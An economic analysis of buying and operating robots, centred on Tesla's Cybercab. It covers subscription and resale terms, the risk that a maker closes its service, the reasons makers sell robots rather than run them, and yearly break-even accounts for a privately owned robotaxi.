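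Under Tesla's Saudi *Subscription Agreement* (2026), the company may change the price only to follow its costs, such as taxes, outside services and inflation. Subscribers can cancel free of charge if a change to the software makes it noticeably worse. Tesla's American subscription agreement for its supervised driving software has no such limit on price, and features are "subject to change". Under the American terms for a package that bundles the driving software with charging and maintenance, Tesla can change or end any feature at any time without notice.

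The Saudi agreement is better in some ways, but it bars subscribers from transferring the subscription without Tesla's written consent and from interfering with the software's restrictions. After the warranty expires, Tesla may stop providing updates because of the car's age or equipment. Under terms like these, an owner can't count on software improvements to keep an old machine competitive.

If something goes wrong, American subscribers can recover at most one monthly payment from Tesla. Under the same limit, the owner of the example robot could get back at most $250 for a month in which she lost $750 of revenue. Disputes go to an arbitrator, who can't hear class actions, unless the subscriber opts out in writing within 30 days or takes a small case to small claims court. The farmers who won $99 million from Deere sued as a class.

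Paying for the software once, up front, has not given owners secure control either. Tesla promised customers who had bought its driving software that they could move it to a new car delivered by March 31, 2026. In January, it extended the offer to cars ordered by that date, then went back to requiring delivery, according to *Tesla Changes Course, Again, On Full-Self Drive Transfer By March 31*. A customer who ordered a car between the two changes could have lost software that cost $8,000 in the United States.

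1X is similarly strict, banning paid use and resale of NEO, though buyers owe no continuing fee. A lower commission wouldn't help them because they can't earn anything from customers.

### The Cybertruck resale clause

Tesla has restricted resale before. In November 2023, shortly before it began delivering its Cybertruck electric pickup, it added a clause to the sales agreement forbidding owners to sell the truck within a year. Fortune's *Tesla changes it minds on plans to sue Cybertruck resellers* (2023) reported that Tesla removed the clause within days. *Tesla Cybertruck $50,000 Anti-Flipping Clause Is Gone Again* (Dnistran, 2024) reports that Tesla restored it a month later and had dropped it again by August 2024. Some owners said it was already missing from their agreements in March.

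An owner with an unforeseen reason to sell had to offer the truck to Tesla first, at its original price minus 25 cents a mile and the cost of wear and repairs. For a $100,000 truck driven 8,000 miles, that came to $98,000 before the deductions for wear and repairs. Tesla could decline the offer, so it could buy the truck when the market price was above the contract price and leave it with the owner when the market price was below. If Tesla declined, the owner still needed its written consent to sell to anyone else. According to a Carscoops headline, one buyer was stuck after Tesla blocked both a resale and a buyback.

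Anyone who broke the rule owed $50,000 or the full sale price, whichever was greater. Dnistran suggests that Tesla dropped the rule because the speculation had ended. Early sellers had asked as much as $350,000 for a Cybertruck, but by August 2024 Tesla could deliver a new one less than a month after an order. The clause applied while scarcity would have let owners resell at an unusual profit, and Tesla removed it once little of that profit remained.

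Tesla appears to have reused the wording. Electrek describes a later agreement with the same $50,000 penalty and deduction of 25 cents a mile. Tesla may remove the clause for Cybercab buyers too, but nothing obliges it to.

### When the company closes the service

A robot can also stop working because nobody is left to run its service. Moxie, a talking robot for young children, cost $799 by 2024 and relied on language models running on remote computers. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, told parents that an investor had withdrawn, that the company was closing and that the robot would soon stop working. Embodied didn't expect to be able to pay refunds.

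Embodied's staff then released OpenMoxie, free server software that runs on a home computer, and an update that let the robot connect to it. Owners who installed the update could keep using a version of Moxie, but they needed some technical skill and an account with a company that supplies language models. This option depended largely on Embodied doing the work before it closed.

Anki, which made a small desktop robot called Vector, closed in 2019, and another company bought its assets and charged a subscription. Volunteers later wrote wire-pod, a free program that replaces the company's servers with a computer in the owner's home. Insteon, which made connected light switches, turned off its servers without warning in 2022. A group of customers then bought the business and restarted the servers.

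A financially healthy company can afford to compensate owners when it ends support for a robot. Amazon stopped supporting the business version of its security robot, Astro, in September 2024, less than a year after launching it. The robots stopped working, but Amazon refunded the price of about $2,350 and added a $300 credit. A contractual right to a refund is worth much less if the seller goes bankrupt.

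The car maker Fisker is probably the closest example for an investor. After Fisker filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, American Lease, a New York company that rents cars to ride-hailing drivers, agreed to buy about 3,300 of its electric cars for up to $46.25 million. American Lease then learned that Fisker couldn't easily move the cars' data to another company's server, so it paid about $2.5 million more for five years of support, or roughly $150 per car per year. A company buying thousands of cars could negotiate this, but the owner of a single car couldn't have paid for the server on their own.

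Volunteers could rescue Moxie and Vector partly because other software could do what the companies' servers had done. A driverless car needs a driving model that regulators accept, and that model may be the failed company's most valuable asset, so its creditors will want to sell it rather than give it away. American bankruptcy law lets some software licensees keep using what they licensed, but doesn't require the failed company to keep its servers running. A humanoid with accessible motors is easier to rescue, since its owners might adapt an open-weight model together.

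Buyers seldom know how long the service will last. In November 2024, US Federal Trade Commission staff examined the web pages of 184 connected products and found that nearly 89% did not state how long the maker would provide software updates.

The risk that the supplier will close has a cost even if it survives. If the example robot's supplier has a 5% chance of closing during the first year, which would make the robot worthless, the owner's expected loss is 5% of $16,000, or $800. She would need to earn another 40 cents an hour to cover it. A contract could reduce this cost by requiring the supplier to leave a working copy of its software with a third party, who would release it if the service ended. Someone renting the robot by the month could stop paying if the service ended.

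### Which restrictions the reasons support

Tesla has good safety reasons to control where a Cybercab drives. The car has no steering wheel, so nobody inside can steer if the software misreads a junction. Tesla needs to be able to close an area overnight and to stop cars with a dangerous fault. Potter reports that federal regulators are also examining how Tesla certified a car without the usual controls. But a car doesn't become more dangerous when its owner sells it without permission, so safety doesn't justify switching it off for that.

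The safety case for the lending rule is weaker, because a friend riding alone in a private Cybercab is in much the same position as a stranger riding in one of Tesla's taxis. Taxi passengers accept Tesla's rules first, but the company could ask an owner's friends to do the same in its app.

Liability would be a stronger reason for Tesla to control how owners use their cars if Tesla accepted more of it. A company that paid for every crash would want to decide who rode in its cars and how far they went. But Muller reports that owners must buy their own insurance, although Tesla's software does all the driving, and that nobody knows yet how insurers will divide responsibility. Tesla will probably still face lawsuits after serious crashes, but an owner who pays for the insurance has a reasonable claim to decide, with her insurer, whether the car may carry paying passengers.

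Local permits may justify a temporary ban on paid work. Axios' *Future of Mobility* reported that Texas had authorized only 45 Cybercabs for driverless operation, and a permit held by Tesla might not cover a private owner's taxi business. Where the law allows private owners to carry passengers, though, the permit doesn't explain why they should need Tesla's consent to use a rival booking platform.

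Including maintenance in the subscription gives Tesla a reason to charge by distance. Suppose tires, windshields and other routine work cost Tesla 4 cents a mile. Maintaining a family car driven 10,000 miles a year would cost it $400, while maintaining a taxi driven 50,000 miles would cost it $2,000. If both owners paid the same subscription, Tesla would lose money on busy taxis or overcharge families. It could instead charge taxi owners for the extra miles, without deciding whom they may work for.

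Preventing speculation is a reason for a short limit on resale, like the Cybertruck's one year, while a product is scarce. Another possible reason is to learn from the first private customers. Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* describes the first deliveries as a small pilot to study how ownership works outside the company's direct control, and Hogan's *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* likens the buyers to beta testers. A company running a trial needs to know who has each car, but it could learn this by requiring sellers to register the new owner. Neither reason would justify a resale limit for the life of the car.

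1X has a better case for keeping NEO in its owner's home at first, because its employees see through the robot's cameras when they steer it, and the household of an owner's customer may not have agreed to that. The case weakens as NEO learns to work without their help.

None of these reasons explains why an owner should accept any price for the software on 30 days' notice. Tesla's Saudi terms already allow for rising costs by linking the price to them.

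## Why a maker would sell robots instead of running them

Tesla already runs Cybercabs as taxis, so it could keep every one it builds. If the cars earned what Musk once forecast, it would be odd for Tesla to sell any of them for $29,990.

### The case against buying

In September 2026, Tesla had just begun asking businesses whether they wanted to buy fleets of Cybercabs, run them on its booking platform and split the revenue. Fred Lambert, who edits the electric-car news site Electrek, objected in *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn’t sell you one* that "Companies don't outsource money machines." In his view, the buyer pays for the car and bears its loss in value, while Tesla keeps the software profit and a cut of every fare.

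Suppose the example robot would clear $9,000 a year for five years, after upkeep and the cost of running its model. At 5% interest, those earnings are worth about $39,000 today. A maker that sold the robot for $20,000 and charged no model fee would give the buyer about $19,000. It would do better to keep the robot, or to raise the price or charge a fee until the buyer earned only the ordinary return.

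The maker also tends to know more than the buyer about how much the robot can earn. Futurism's *Loss Leader* relays a report in The Information that Musk buried an internal analysis in which the Cybercab looked unlikely to sell well or make a profit. Rohan Patel, a former Tesla executive, recalled "lots of modeling" that found a slow payback.

Lambert's objection is strongest against the most extreme forecasts. Tesla North's *Tesla Cybercab Math* (2026) describes a model by the analyst Cern Basher in which an owner who reinvests all profits turns $6,000 of savings into more than 300 Cybercabs within three years. If that were possible, Tesla could turn a fleet of 500 into 150,000 in the same time without selling any cars.

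But the objection assumes that a robot earns the same whoever runs it, and that the maker can pay for, maintain and find work for every robot it builds.

### When selling pays better

A maker that is short of money can gain by selling a profitable robot. Suppose a small company builds a robot for $8,000, sells it for $20,000, and repeats this every three months, putting all the money into the next batch. After four rounds, it has $312,500. If it had kept its first robot, it would have that robot and about $9,000. Selling is the faster way to grow until the company runs out of buyers or factory space, even though each robot would eventually have earned more than its price.

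A lack of cash doesn't explain why Tesla would sell Cybercabs instead of running them. Huxiu's *如果Cybercab真能赚钱，特斯拉为什么要卖给你* (2026) puts Tesla's cash at more than $45 billion and the Cybercab factory's capacity at more than 125,000 cars a year. Even at the retail price, a year's output would cost less than a tenth of that cash.

Huxiu argues that approvals and day-to-day operations hold Tesla back. In mid-November, Texas had 573 Cybercabs on its register of driverless vehicles, a tiny fraction of what the factory can build. Axios reported 45, probably from an earlier list. Private buyers bring their own money and parking spaces, and can wait while regulators approve one city after another.

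A private Cybercab needs the same approvals as one of Tesla's taxis and can't drive anywhere Tesla doesn't support, but its buyer supplies parking, cleaning and their own demand for trips. If Tesla already has enough taxis for Austin's passengers, another one would mostly stand idle, while a household might pay $29,990 to buy it for its own trips. So a company can run a very profitable fleet and still prefer to sell the next car.

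Passing on risk is a weaker reason for selling than Lambert suggests. Low demand on one street hardly matters to a maker with thousands of robots in many cities, but it could cost the owner of a single robot a year's income. A careful buyer would want a lower price for taking that risk, so the maker gains little by passing it on. It gains more by passing on risks that affect every robot at once, such as a ban, because those risks already threaten the rest of its business.

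The buyer may also run the robot better than the maker could. Restaurant chains have faced this question for decades.

### What franchise chains keep and what they sell

A franchise chain runs some outlets itself, and independent owners, called franchisees, pay for and run the rest under its brand. Franchisees usually pay an upfront fee and then a royalty, often around 5% or 6% of sales. They run about 95% of McDonald's restaurants, although McDonald's could afford to run far more itself.

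In 1969, Alfred Oxenfeldt and Anthony Kelly made a prediction close to Lambert's argument, that a young chain would franchise because it lacked money and later buy back its best outlets. Francine Lafontaine and Kathryn Shaw tested this in a 2005 study that followed American chains through the 1980s and 1990s. After their early years, most chains settled at a fairly stable mix of franchised and company-owned outlets, with the company owning about 15% on average. Chains with more valuable brands owned a larger share, probably because a careless franchisee could do them more damage.

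Distance also affects the choice. James Brickley and Frederick Dark found in 1987 that chains tended to run the outlets near their own offices and franchise the distant ones, which are harder to supervise.

Owners also work harder than hired managers. In 1967, John Shelton compared outlets of one restaurant chain that had switched between company managers and franchisees. Sales were about the same under both kinds of operator, but profit was 9.5% of sales under franchisees and 1.8% under company managers. Some of the difference may be pay for the owners' long hours. Even so, an outlet that the chain found barely worth keeping could be a decent business for a franchisee.

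Some franchisees earn rent, meaning income above the ordinary return. Patrick Kaufmann and Lafontaine estimated in 1994 that a new McDonald's franchisee could expect several hundred thousand dollars of it over a 20-year contract. McDonald's could have charged more, but it wanted owners who would work in their restaurants, and few such people were rich. The rent also gave owners a good reason not to lose the franchise. The average franchisee does less well. Timothy Bates compared American franchises that opened in the mid-1980s with independent businesses of the same age, and found that the franchises had more capital but earned lower profits and were less likely to survive.

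McDonald's lets its franchisees earn more than they could elsewhere because it needs their effort. The owner of a driverless car contributes much less, since the software drives and the supplier can check the car remotely, so the maker has little reason to let her earn extra. The owner of a cleaning robot is closer to a franchisee if she finds the customers, carries the robot upstairs and puts things right when it breaks a vase.

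### Why a maker might prefer to lease

A maker with a valuable robot and no close rivals has another reason not to sell. In 1972, the economist Ronald Coase imagined one person who owned all the land in the United States and wanted to sell some of it at a high price. After that sale, the owner would gain by selling the rest more cheaply. Buyers would expect this and refuse to pay the high price.

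Jeremy Bulow showed in 1982 how leasing avoids the problem. In the example town, each robot brings in $30,000 a year when there are ten, and every extra robot lowers that by $1,000. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that one company makes all the robots, that they last two years and cost nothing to build or run, and that there is no interest.

| | Maker leases | Maker sells |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in the town, year 1 | 20 | 16 |
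| Robots in the town, year 2 | 20 | 28 |
| Price, year 1 | $20,000 for the year | $36,000 to own |
| Price, year 2 | $20,000 for the year | $12,000 to own |
| Maker's income over two years | $800,000 | $720,000 |

The maker would like to sell 20 robots at $40,000 each, which would also bring in $800,000. But in the second year it could make another $100,000 by selling ten more at $10,000 each, which would cost each of the first 20 owners $10,000 of income. Buyers who expect this won't pay $40,000. A maker that leases doesn't have this temptation, because any extra robot lowers the rent it collects on all the others.

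Companies with this kind of power did prefer leasing. IBM only leased its tabulating machines, and United Shoe Machinery only leased its most important shoemaking machines, until American antitrust cases in the 1950s made both companies offer them for sale. This gives Lambert's objection some support. But where competition sets the price, as in humanoid robots, a maker can't keep the price up by leasing, so it has less reason to avoid selling.

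Selling a robot with a compulsory fee for its AI model is partly leasing it. If Tesla sold so many Cybercabs that fares fell, owners could not afford as high a subscription fee, so Tesla would share the loss.

Coase also suggested that a seller could promise to buy the goods back at a fixed price. Car makers have had to do this. Hertz announced in 2021 that it would buy 100,000 Teslas, then lost heavily when Tesla cut its prices and resale values fell. Tim Albertsen, head of the leasing company Ayvens, said his industry needed "some kind of protection" against makers' future pricing (Fortune, May 2024). All makers of electric cars were already offering leasing companies buy-back guarantees, according to a McKinsey partner (Fortune, February 2024).

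### Tesla's own Cybercabs and the ones it sells

Tesla divides ownership of its Cybercabs much as a franchise chain with a valuable brand divides ownership of its outlets. Hogan reports that on the October 2026 earnings call, Musk said "the vast majority" of Cybercabs would be "essentially Tesla-owned". All the cars then coming off the line were going into Tesla's own fleet, and the first sales to customers are a small trial.

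Tesla's prices give a rough idea of what it expects another taxi to earn. Each buyer pays $29,990 and then $299 a month. Over five years at 5% interest, the subscription is worth about $15,500 at the time of sale, which brings the total to about $45,500. Tesla would collect the same by keeping the car if it earned about $10,500 a year after expenses as a taxi. Musk has said that $299 is too high and that about $115 would be right, according to Huxiu. At that fee, the taxi would have to earn about $8,300 a year.

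So if Tesla is pricing the car to make money, it seems to expect its next taxi to clear at most about a third of the $30,000 that Musk forecast in 2019. The figure could be lower, because the subscription also has to cover maintenance, or higher if Tesla plans to take a commission from owners later. A company running a small trial may also accept a loss on each car to learn from its first buyers, so the estimate is more reliable for the offer to fleets, if Tesla makes it on similar terms.

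Investors give Tesla another motive to get more cars on the road. Huxiu reports that Morgan Stanley values a Tesla share at $410, of which $123 comes from ride-hailing. Sales would help show that people will pay for cars without a steering wheel.

Some of the businesses drawn to the fleet offer look poorly equipped to judge it. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleets are the new crypto treasury for zombie companies*, describes KIDZ AI, a children's coding school that had started holding cryptocurrency. The company was worth $2.4 million and wanted 500 robotaxis, which would cost about $15 million at retail.

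### MisterGreen's Teslas

Lambert's main example is MisterGreen, a Dutch leasing company that bought more than 4,000 Teslas. In its 2022 annual report, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla rental fleet that bought into Elon Musk's self-driving lies goes bankrupt*, the company said it chose the cars partly because they were ready for self-driving, and it predicted better resale values. By late 2024, MisterGreen was advertising a fleet "ready to be awakened into robotaxis" and inviting Uber drivers to lease several cars each.

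Lambert writes that MisterGreen went bankrupt in December 2025, but Newmobility.news' *Tesla residual values sink Dutch single-brand leasing firm MisterGreen* (2025) describes a winding-down in which the company sold its cars to other leasing firms because no buyer would take on its debts. Private investors had lent MisterGreen more than €20 million, and many had received no interest for months.

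Falling car prices would have ruined MisterGreen even if it had never considered robotaxis. MisterGreen's *Basisprospectus* (2023), published for investors that January, valued 3,906 cars at €163 million at the end of September 2022. The owners' equity was only about €13.6 million, so a fall of little more than 8% in the cars' value would wipe it out. Days after the date on the prospectus, Tesla cut its prices in Europe and the United States, by as much as a fifth on some versions. MisterGreen wrote €41.3 million off the value of its fleet for 2023, according to NL Times' *Tesla leasing firm in crisis after losing €41.3 million in value* (2025). That was about three times its equity at the time of the prospectus.

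The same thing would happen to the owner of the example robot if she borrowed as heavily. Her robot is worth $16,000 after a year, and on MisterGreen's terms she would own only about $1,330 of that. The price cut described earlier, from $20,000 to $16,000 for a new robot, would reduce the value of hers by $3,200.

Tesla had agreed to buy back about a quarter of MisterGreen's fleet at set prices, but it stopped offering that option on new cars in 2019. In 2021 and most of 2022, MisterGreen sold its used cars for more than their book value, so the lack of a guarantee on newer cars may not have seemed urgent.

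The cost of the missing software is smaller and easier to estimate. According to a post reproduced in *He won a victory for Tesla's European owners* (Hetzner, 2025), MisterGreen bought the full self-driving package for about 1,500 cars between 2020 and 2023. A Swedish owner in the article paid about $8,000 for it. At that price, MisterGreen would have spent about $12 million on software it couldn't use in Europe, roughly a quarter of the write-down. The two losses may overlap, since the package was part of each car's cost.

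The promise of robotaxi income probably did more harm by encouraging MisterGreen to buy only Teslas. Leasing firms with many brands also lost money on electric cars, but they had other cars to fall back on. The Dutch market was also weakening as subsidies shrank and Musk's politics put off some buyers.

Working software would have helped, but perhaps not enough. Tesla sells the same software on its new cars, so a cheaper new Tesla would still have lowered the price of a used one. Nearly four years after the prospectus, European owners still can't earn money this way. The Dutch car-sharing company MyWheels put its first Tesla with the driving software into service in 2026, but the customer at the wheel is still responsible, according to Newmobility.news' *MyWheels puts Tesla FSD in shared cars* (2026).

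### Companies that make bitcoin-mining machines

Bitcoin mining is a cleaner test of Lambert's argument, because the maker and the buyer can do the same thing with the machine. A mining machine is a computer that competes to earn new bitcoins. It needs only electricity and free software, and everybody sells the coins at the same price. The network issues a nearly fixed number of coins a day, so each new machine reduces what the others earn.

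Bitmain, a Chinese company that was then the largest maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines, published its accounts in 2018 when it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. It earned about 90% of its 2017 revenue by selling machines and about 8% by mining for itself. In the first half of 2018, those figures were about 94% and 3%.

Buyers' results depended almost entirely on when they bought. During 2017, the bitcoin price rose about fourteenfold while competition from other machines rose about sixfold, so a machine bought in January earned more than twice as many dollars a day by December. In the first half of 2018, the price fell by more than half and competition more than doubled, so a machine bought in January had lost about four-fifths of its daily income by July.

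Bitmain sold most of its machines in both periods, so its willingness to sell would not have helped a buyer tell a good year from a bad one. It could charge more for a machine when mining looked profitable, so buyers in January 2018 were paying in advance for income that never came. Bitmain's accounts don't show what individual machines earned.

### How a buyer can read an offer

An offer to sell a robot is good evidence that the maker would rather have the sale price than one more robot in its fleet. The offer doesn't show that the robots already in the fleet lose money, or that the buyer's robot will.

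Buyers might also learn something from the share of robots the maker keeps. Nancy Gallini and Nancy Lutz argued in 1992 that a chain with a good business could prove it to franchisees by running some outlets itself and taking its income as royalties, since it would earn less from both if the outlets did badly. On that reasoning, Musk's plan to keep most Cybercabs is an encouraging sign for driverless taxis in general, though not for the few he will sell. But when Lafontaine tested the theory on franchise contracts in 1993, she found little support for it, so it is a weak guide for buyers.

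A buyback guarantee is stronger evidence because the maker loses money if the robot's value falls below the promised price. If the example robot's maker promised to buy it back for $16,000 after a year, the maker would bear the $3,200 loss from the price cut instead of the owner. A maker that expects to cut its prices soon will be reluctant to promise this, so asking for a guarantee can help buyers judge whether a cut is likely.

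Without a guarantee, a buyer who expects to earn rent needs to know what she can do with the robot that its maker can't. She might have a contract to clean an office tower, or regular customers who trust her with their keys. Simply listing the robot on the maker's own platform gives her no advantage, because the maker could do that itself.

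## One year's accounts for an owned robot

The Cybercab is the first robot on sale with enough public prices to draw up a full year's accounts. Private buyers still need Tesla's authorization to carry paying passengers, so the accounts below are for an owner in Austin or Dallas who has that authorization.

### What the car costs in a year

The car costs $29,990 before tax. If it lasts five years as a taxi and is then worth nothing, its user cost at 5% interest is $6,927 a year. The $299 monthly subscription adds $3,588 a year. According to Muller, it covers autonomous driving, connectivity, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tires and windshields. The owner still pays for insurance, registration, charging and parking, according to Radar Digital's *Tesla Cybercab costs US$ 29,990 and requires a monthly subscription* (2026).

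Teslarati reports a 48-kilowatt-hour battery and a range of 290 to 300 miles, which is about 0.16 kilowatt-hours a mile, or 0.18 if a tenth is lost in charging. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity costs a little under 4 cents a mile. Public fast chargers could easily cost twice as much.

The insurance and cleaning figures are guesses. The accounts use $4,000 a year for insurance. AAA, the American motoring association, puts full coverage for a typical new car with a private driver at about $1,700 a year, but no insurer has published a price for a privately owned driverless taxi. For cleaning, the accounts use $10 a day, which pays for roughly half an hour of work. That may be low, since Patrick Bösch and colleagues expected cleaning to be one of the largest costs of a driverless taxi in a 2018 Swiss study.

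| Yearly cost | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| User cost of the car | $6,927 | $29,990 over five years at 5% |
| Subscription | $3,588 | $299 a month |
| Insurance | $4,000 | Assumed |
| Cleaning | $3,650 | Assumed, $10 a day |
| Parking and registration | $1,500 | Assumed |
| Fixed costs | $19,665 | |
| Electricity | $2,000 | 50,000 miles at 4 cents |
| Total | $21,665 | |

The 50,000 miles are also an assumption, because Tesla doesn't publish miles or rides per car. For comparison, Live in the Future estimates that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, provides about 24 rides per car per day, based on 500,000 rides a week and 3,000 cars. An analyst's revenue estimate puts that at about $118,000 per car per year.

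A taxi also drives empty on its way to the next passenger or to a charger. Alejandro Henao measured this by driving for Uber and Lyft around Denver, and in a 2019 study he and Wesley Marshall reported that 41% of the miles were empty. If 40% of the Cybercab's miles are empty, it drives 30,000 paid miles a year. That is about 16 five-mile rides a day, a third fewer than Waymo's cars give.

### What riders pay

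FOX 4's *Tesla Robotaxi launches in Dallas* gives an introductory fare of $3.25 plus $1.00 a mile. Live in the Future reports $3.00 plus $1.40 a mile in Austin. EVANNEX's *Tesla's Unsupervised Robotaxi service expands to two new Texas cities* and BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi vs. Uber*, both from shops that sell Tesla accessories, relay fares posted by riders.

| Ride | Fare | Fare per mile |
|---|---|---|
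| Dallas, five miles at the introductory rate | $8.25 | $1.65 |
| Austin, five miles | $10.00 | $2.00 |
| Dallas, 2.25 miles, reported by a rider | $6.15 | $2.73 |
| Houston, 4.13 miles, reported by a rider | $8.78 | $2.13 |
| Cybercab ride in heavy traffic, September 2026 | not given | $1.41 |

The Dallas rider paid about 12% more than the published rate implies, so the rate may leave something out. Short trips cost more per mile because of the base fare.

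Tesla's fares are higher in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its cars still carry a human safety driver. The price-comparison company Obi (2026) found that they averaged $1.99 a kilometer, or $3.20 a mile, less than half of what Waymo, Uber and Lyft charged. But riders waited longer for a Tesla. Tesla had about 156 cars in the area when Waymo had about 1,000, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026).

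These fares may not last, because Tesla is entering cities where Waymo and Uber already operate and has good reason to charge little at first. The accounts use Austin's $2.00 a mile as today's fare.

### The break-even fare

The owner breaks even when

fare per paid mile = (yearly fixed costs + running cost per mile × total miles) ÷ (paid miles × (1 − commission))

With the 25% commission at the bottom of Musk's 2019 range, that is

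($19,665 + $0.04 × 50,000) ÷ (30,000 × 0.75) = $21,665 ÷ 22,500 = $0.96

The car costs 43 cents for every mile it drives. Only 60% of the miles earn a fare, so the owner needs 72 cents from each paid mile to break even. Tesla keeps a quarter of the fare, so the fare has to be 96 cents a mile.

At $2.00 a mile, the owner takes in $60,000, pays Tesla $15,000 in commission, and has $23,335 of rent left after all her costs. So a car could plausibly earn its owner a living at current fares. Whether it does depends on how many miles it drives and what happens to the fare.

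| Total miles a year | Paid miles | Break-even fare, $299 a month | Break-even fare, $115 a month | Rent at $1.00 a mile | Rent at $1.65 | Rent at $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 18,000 | $1.55 | $1.38 | –$7,365 | $1,410 | $6,135 |
| 50,000 | 30,000 | $0.96 | $0.86 | $835 | $15,460 | $23,335 |
| 70,000 | 42,000 | $0.71 | $0.64 | $9,035 | $29,510 | $40,535 |

The rent columns use the $299 fee. At $115, every figure in them rises by $2,208.

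Musk suggested the lower fee, writing that the Cybercab subscription should cost about what other Tesla owners pay for the driving software and connectivity together, according to TMTPost's *马斯克称Cybercab每月299美元自动驾驶订阅费太高*. But those owners buy their own tires, while the Cybercab subscription now covers routine maintenance. If that maintenance costs 4 cents a mile and Tesla stopped covering it, a taxi owner would save $2,208 a year on the subscription and spend $2,000 more on upkeep. Musk hasn't said whether the lower price would include maintenance, and Tesla hasn't changed the fee.

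The guesses affect the break-even fare more than the subscription does. Insurance at $10,000 would raise it to $1.23. It would be $1.16 if half the miles were empty, $1.14 if the car lasted only three years, and $1.03 with a 30% commission. With all four changes, it would be $1.81, more than Dallas's introductory rate and not much less than Austin's. Texas sales tax, which the accounts leave out, would add about 2 cents.

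Tesla's price for the car is another reason for caution. The sale price and five years of subscriptions are worth about as much to Tesla as a taxi that clears $10,500 a year. A car with 30,000 paid miles a year would clear that, after insurance, cleaning, parking and electricity, at a fare of 72 cents a mile. At $2.00 a mile, it would need only five or six rides a day. Tesla may expect fares to fall a long way or extra cars to stand idle, or it may be selling the first few cheaply as a trial. In the first two cases, $23,335 is far too high a forecast for the next buyer.

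### The arithmetic of the 2019 forecast

Electrek recalls that Musk's $30,000 was a yearly gross profit per car. At the 2019 event, Tesla put the cost of running a robotaxi at less than 18 cents a mile and the gross profit at about 65 cents a mile, with 90,000 miles of driving a year. Multiplying 65 cents by 90,000 gives $58,500, about twice the forecast. The numbers fit if only half the miles carry a passenger and the 65 cents applies to those:

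45,000 paid miles × $0.65 = $29,250

Each paid mile then has to cover 18 cents for itself and 18 cents for an empty mile, so the fare comes to about $1.00.

That fare leaves nothing for Tesla's commission. For the owner to make 65 cents a mile after paying Tesla 25%, riders would have to pay about $1.35 a mile. The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from a fare of exactly $1.00. It leaves out the price of the car, since Musk's figure was a gross profit.

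| Assumption changed | Owner's yearly income before paying for the car |
|---|---|
| None: $1.00 fare, 90,000 miles, half of them paid, 18 cents a mile | $28,800 |
| Tesla takes 25% of the fare | $17,550 |
| The Cybercab's costs replace the 18 cents | $17,412 |
| The car drives 50,000 miles instead of 90,000 | $4,012 |
| Riders pay $2.00 a mile instead of $1.00 | $22,762 |

Musk's estimate of the Cybercab's running cost is surprisingly plausible. At 90,000 miles a year, the subscription, insurance, cleaning, parking and electricity come to 18 cents a mile, although the insurance and cleaning figures are guesses.

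The mileage is the weak assumption. To drive 90,000 miles a year, a car has to cover 247 miles every day, which takes more than 15 hours at 16 miles an hour. A single taxi in a busy city might do that, but there isn't enough demand late at night for every taxi to do it. At 50,000 miles and a $1.00 fare, the owner gets $4,012, which is less than the $6,927 user cost of the car.

Doubling the fare to today's Austin level more than makes up for the lower mileage. The owner then clears $15,835 after paying for the car, about half of what Musk forecast. But Musk's 2019 forecast was for a mature service that had become much cheaper than Uber. At his fare of $1.00, the owner loses money unless her car is unusually busy.

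Nobody has earned this income so far. Electrek reports that some owners paid as much as $15,000 for Tesla's driving software, partly because of the forecast, but none of them can run their car as a robotaxi.

### Four ways the money could divide

The next table shows the yearly result for one Cybercab with 30,000 paid miles. The riders' gain is the difference between the robotaxi fare and $3.00 a mile, the top of the range Musk gave in 2019 for ride-hailing with a human driver. Tesla's column is the commission plus the subscription, before subtracting its own costs for software, maintenance and remote staff.

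| Case | Fare per mile | Subscription per month | Owner's rent | Tesla receives | Riders save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's fares | $2.00 | $299 | $23,335 | $18,588 | $30,000 |
| Fares competed down to cost | $0.96 | $299 | $0 | $10,810 | $61,113 |
| Tesla raises its fee to the limit at today's fares | $2.00 | $2,821 | –$6,927 | $48,850 | $30,000 |
| Permits keep robotaxis scarce | $2.75 | $299 | $40,210 | $24,213 | $7,500 |

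As more people buy Cybercabs, competition pushes fares down to cost, and riders gain nearly everything the owner loses. Tesla's commission is a share of the fare, so it loses $7,778 a year on this car, compared with the owner's $23,335. By then, Tesla also collects commissions on far more cars.

Tesla sets the fares on its own platform, so it might keep them at $2.00. New owners would then join until each car had only about 13,700 paid miles, fewer than eight rides a day, and owners would again earn just the ordinary return. The first few hundred private cars might not hurt anybody, because Tesla's waits are long and more cars would bring in riders who now give up and call an Uber.

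Households that lend out a car they already own could push fares below 96 cents. Suppose a household adds 20,000 taxi miles a year to its own driving. It spends an extra $2,300 on insurance, $1,800 on cleaning and $800 on electricity, and the car loses perhaps $2,400 more in value. Because the household already pays for the subscription and the parking space, it breaks even on the taxi work at about 81 cents a mile.

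**Tesla raises its fee.** At $2.00 a mile, a paid-off car earns $30,262 a year more than it costs to run. Tesla could raise the subscription by up to that amount before the owner would do better to park the car. If it took the full amount, she would lose her whole investment. A buyer who foresaw the increase would not buy the car if she expected the fee to exceed about $2,240 a month.

The owner has the same amount at risk if fares fall to 96 cents. A subscription of $876 a month would then take all of the $6,927 that pays for her car. Her best protection is probably that a very large increase in the subscription price would ruin Tesla's chances of selling more cars.

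**Permits.** This is the best case for an owner, but only if she holds the permit herself. If the state or city gives the permits to Tesla, Tesla can decide whose cars use them, and the $40,210 would go to Tesla through a higher subscription price or commission, as in the third case.

Who benefits from a lower subscription also depends on the case. If Tesla cut it to $115 and kept covering maintenance, the owner with a permit would keep the extra $2,208 a year. Where anyone can buy a Cybercab, she would keep it only until fares fell by 10 cents, and then it would go to riders.

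### A Cybercab for the household's own trips

Private buyers can use the car for themselves today within Tesla's service areas. Suppose a household rides 10,000 miles a year in it, keeps it for ten years and parks it at home.

Over ten years the car's user cost falls to $3,884 a year. The subscription adds $3,588, insurance $1,700, registration about $275 and electricity $400. The total is $9,847 a year, or 98 cents a mile. Potter puts the cost of the car and its subscription at about $65,600 over the same ten years, more than half of it for the subscription.

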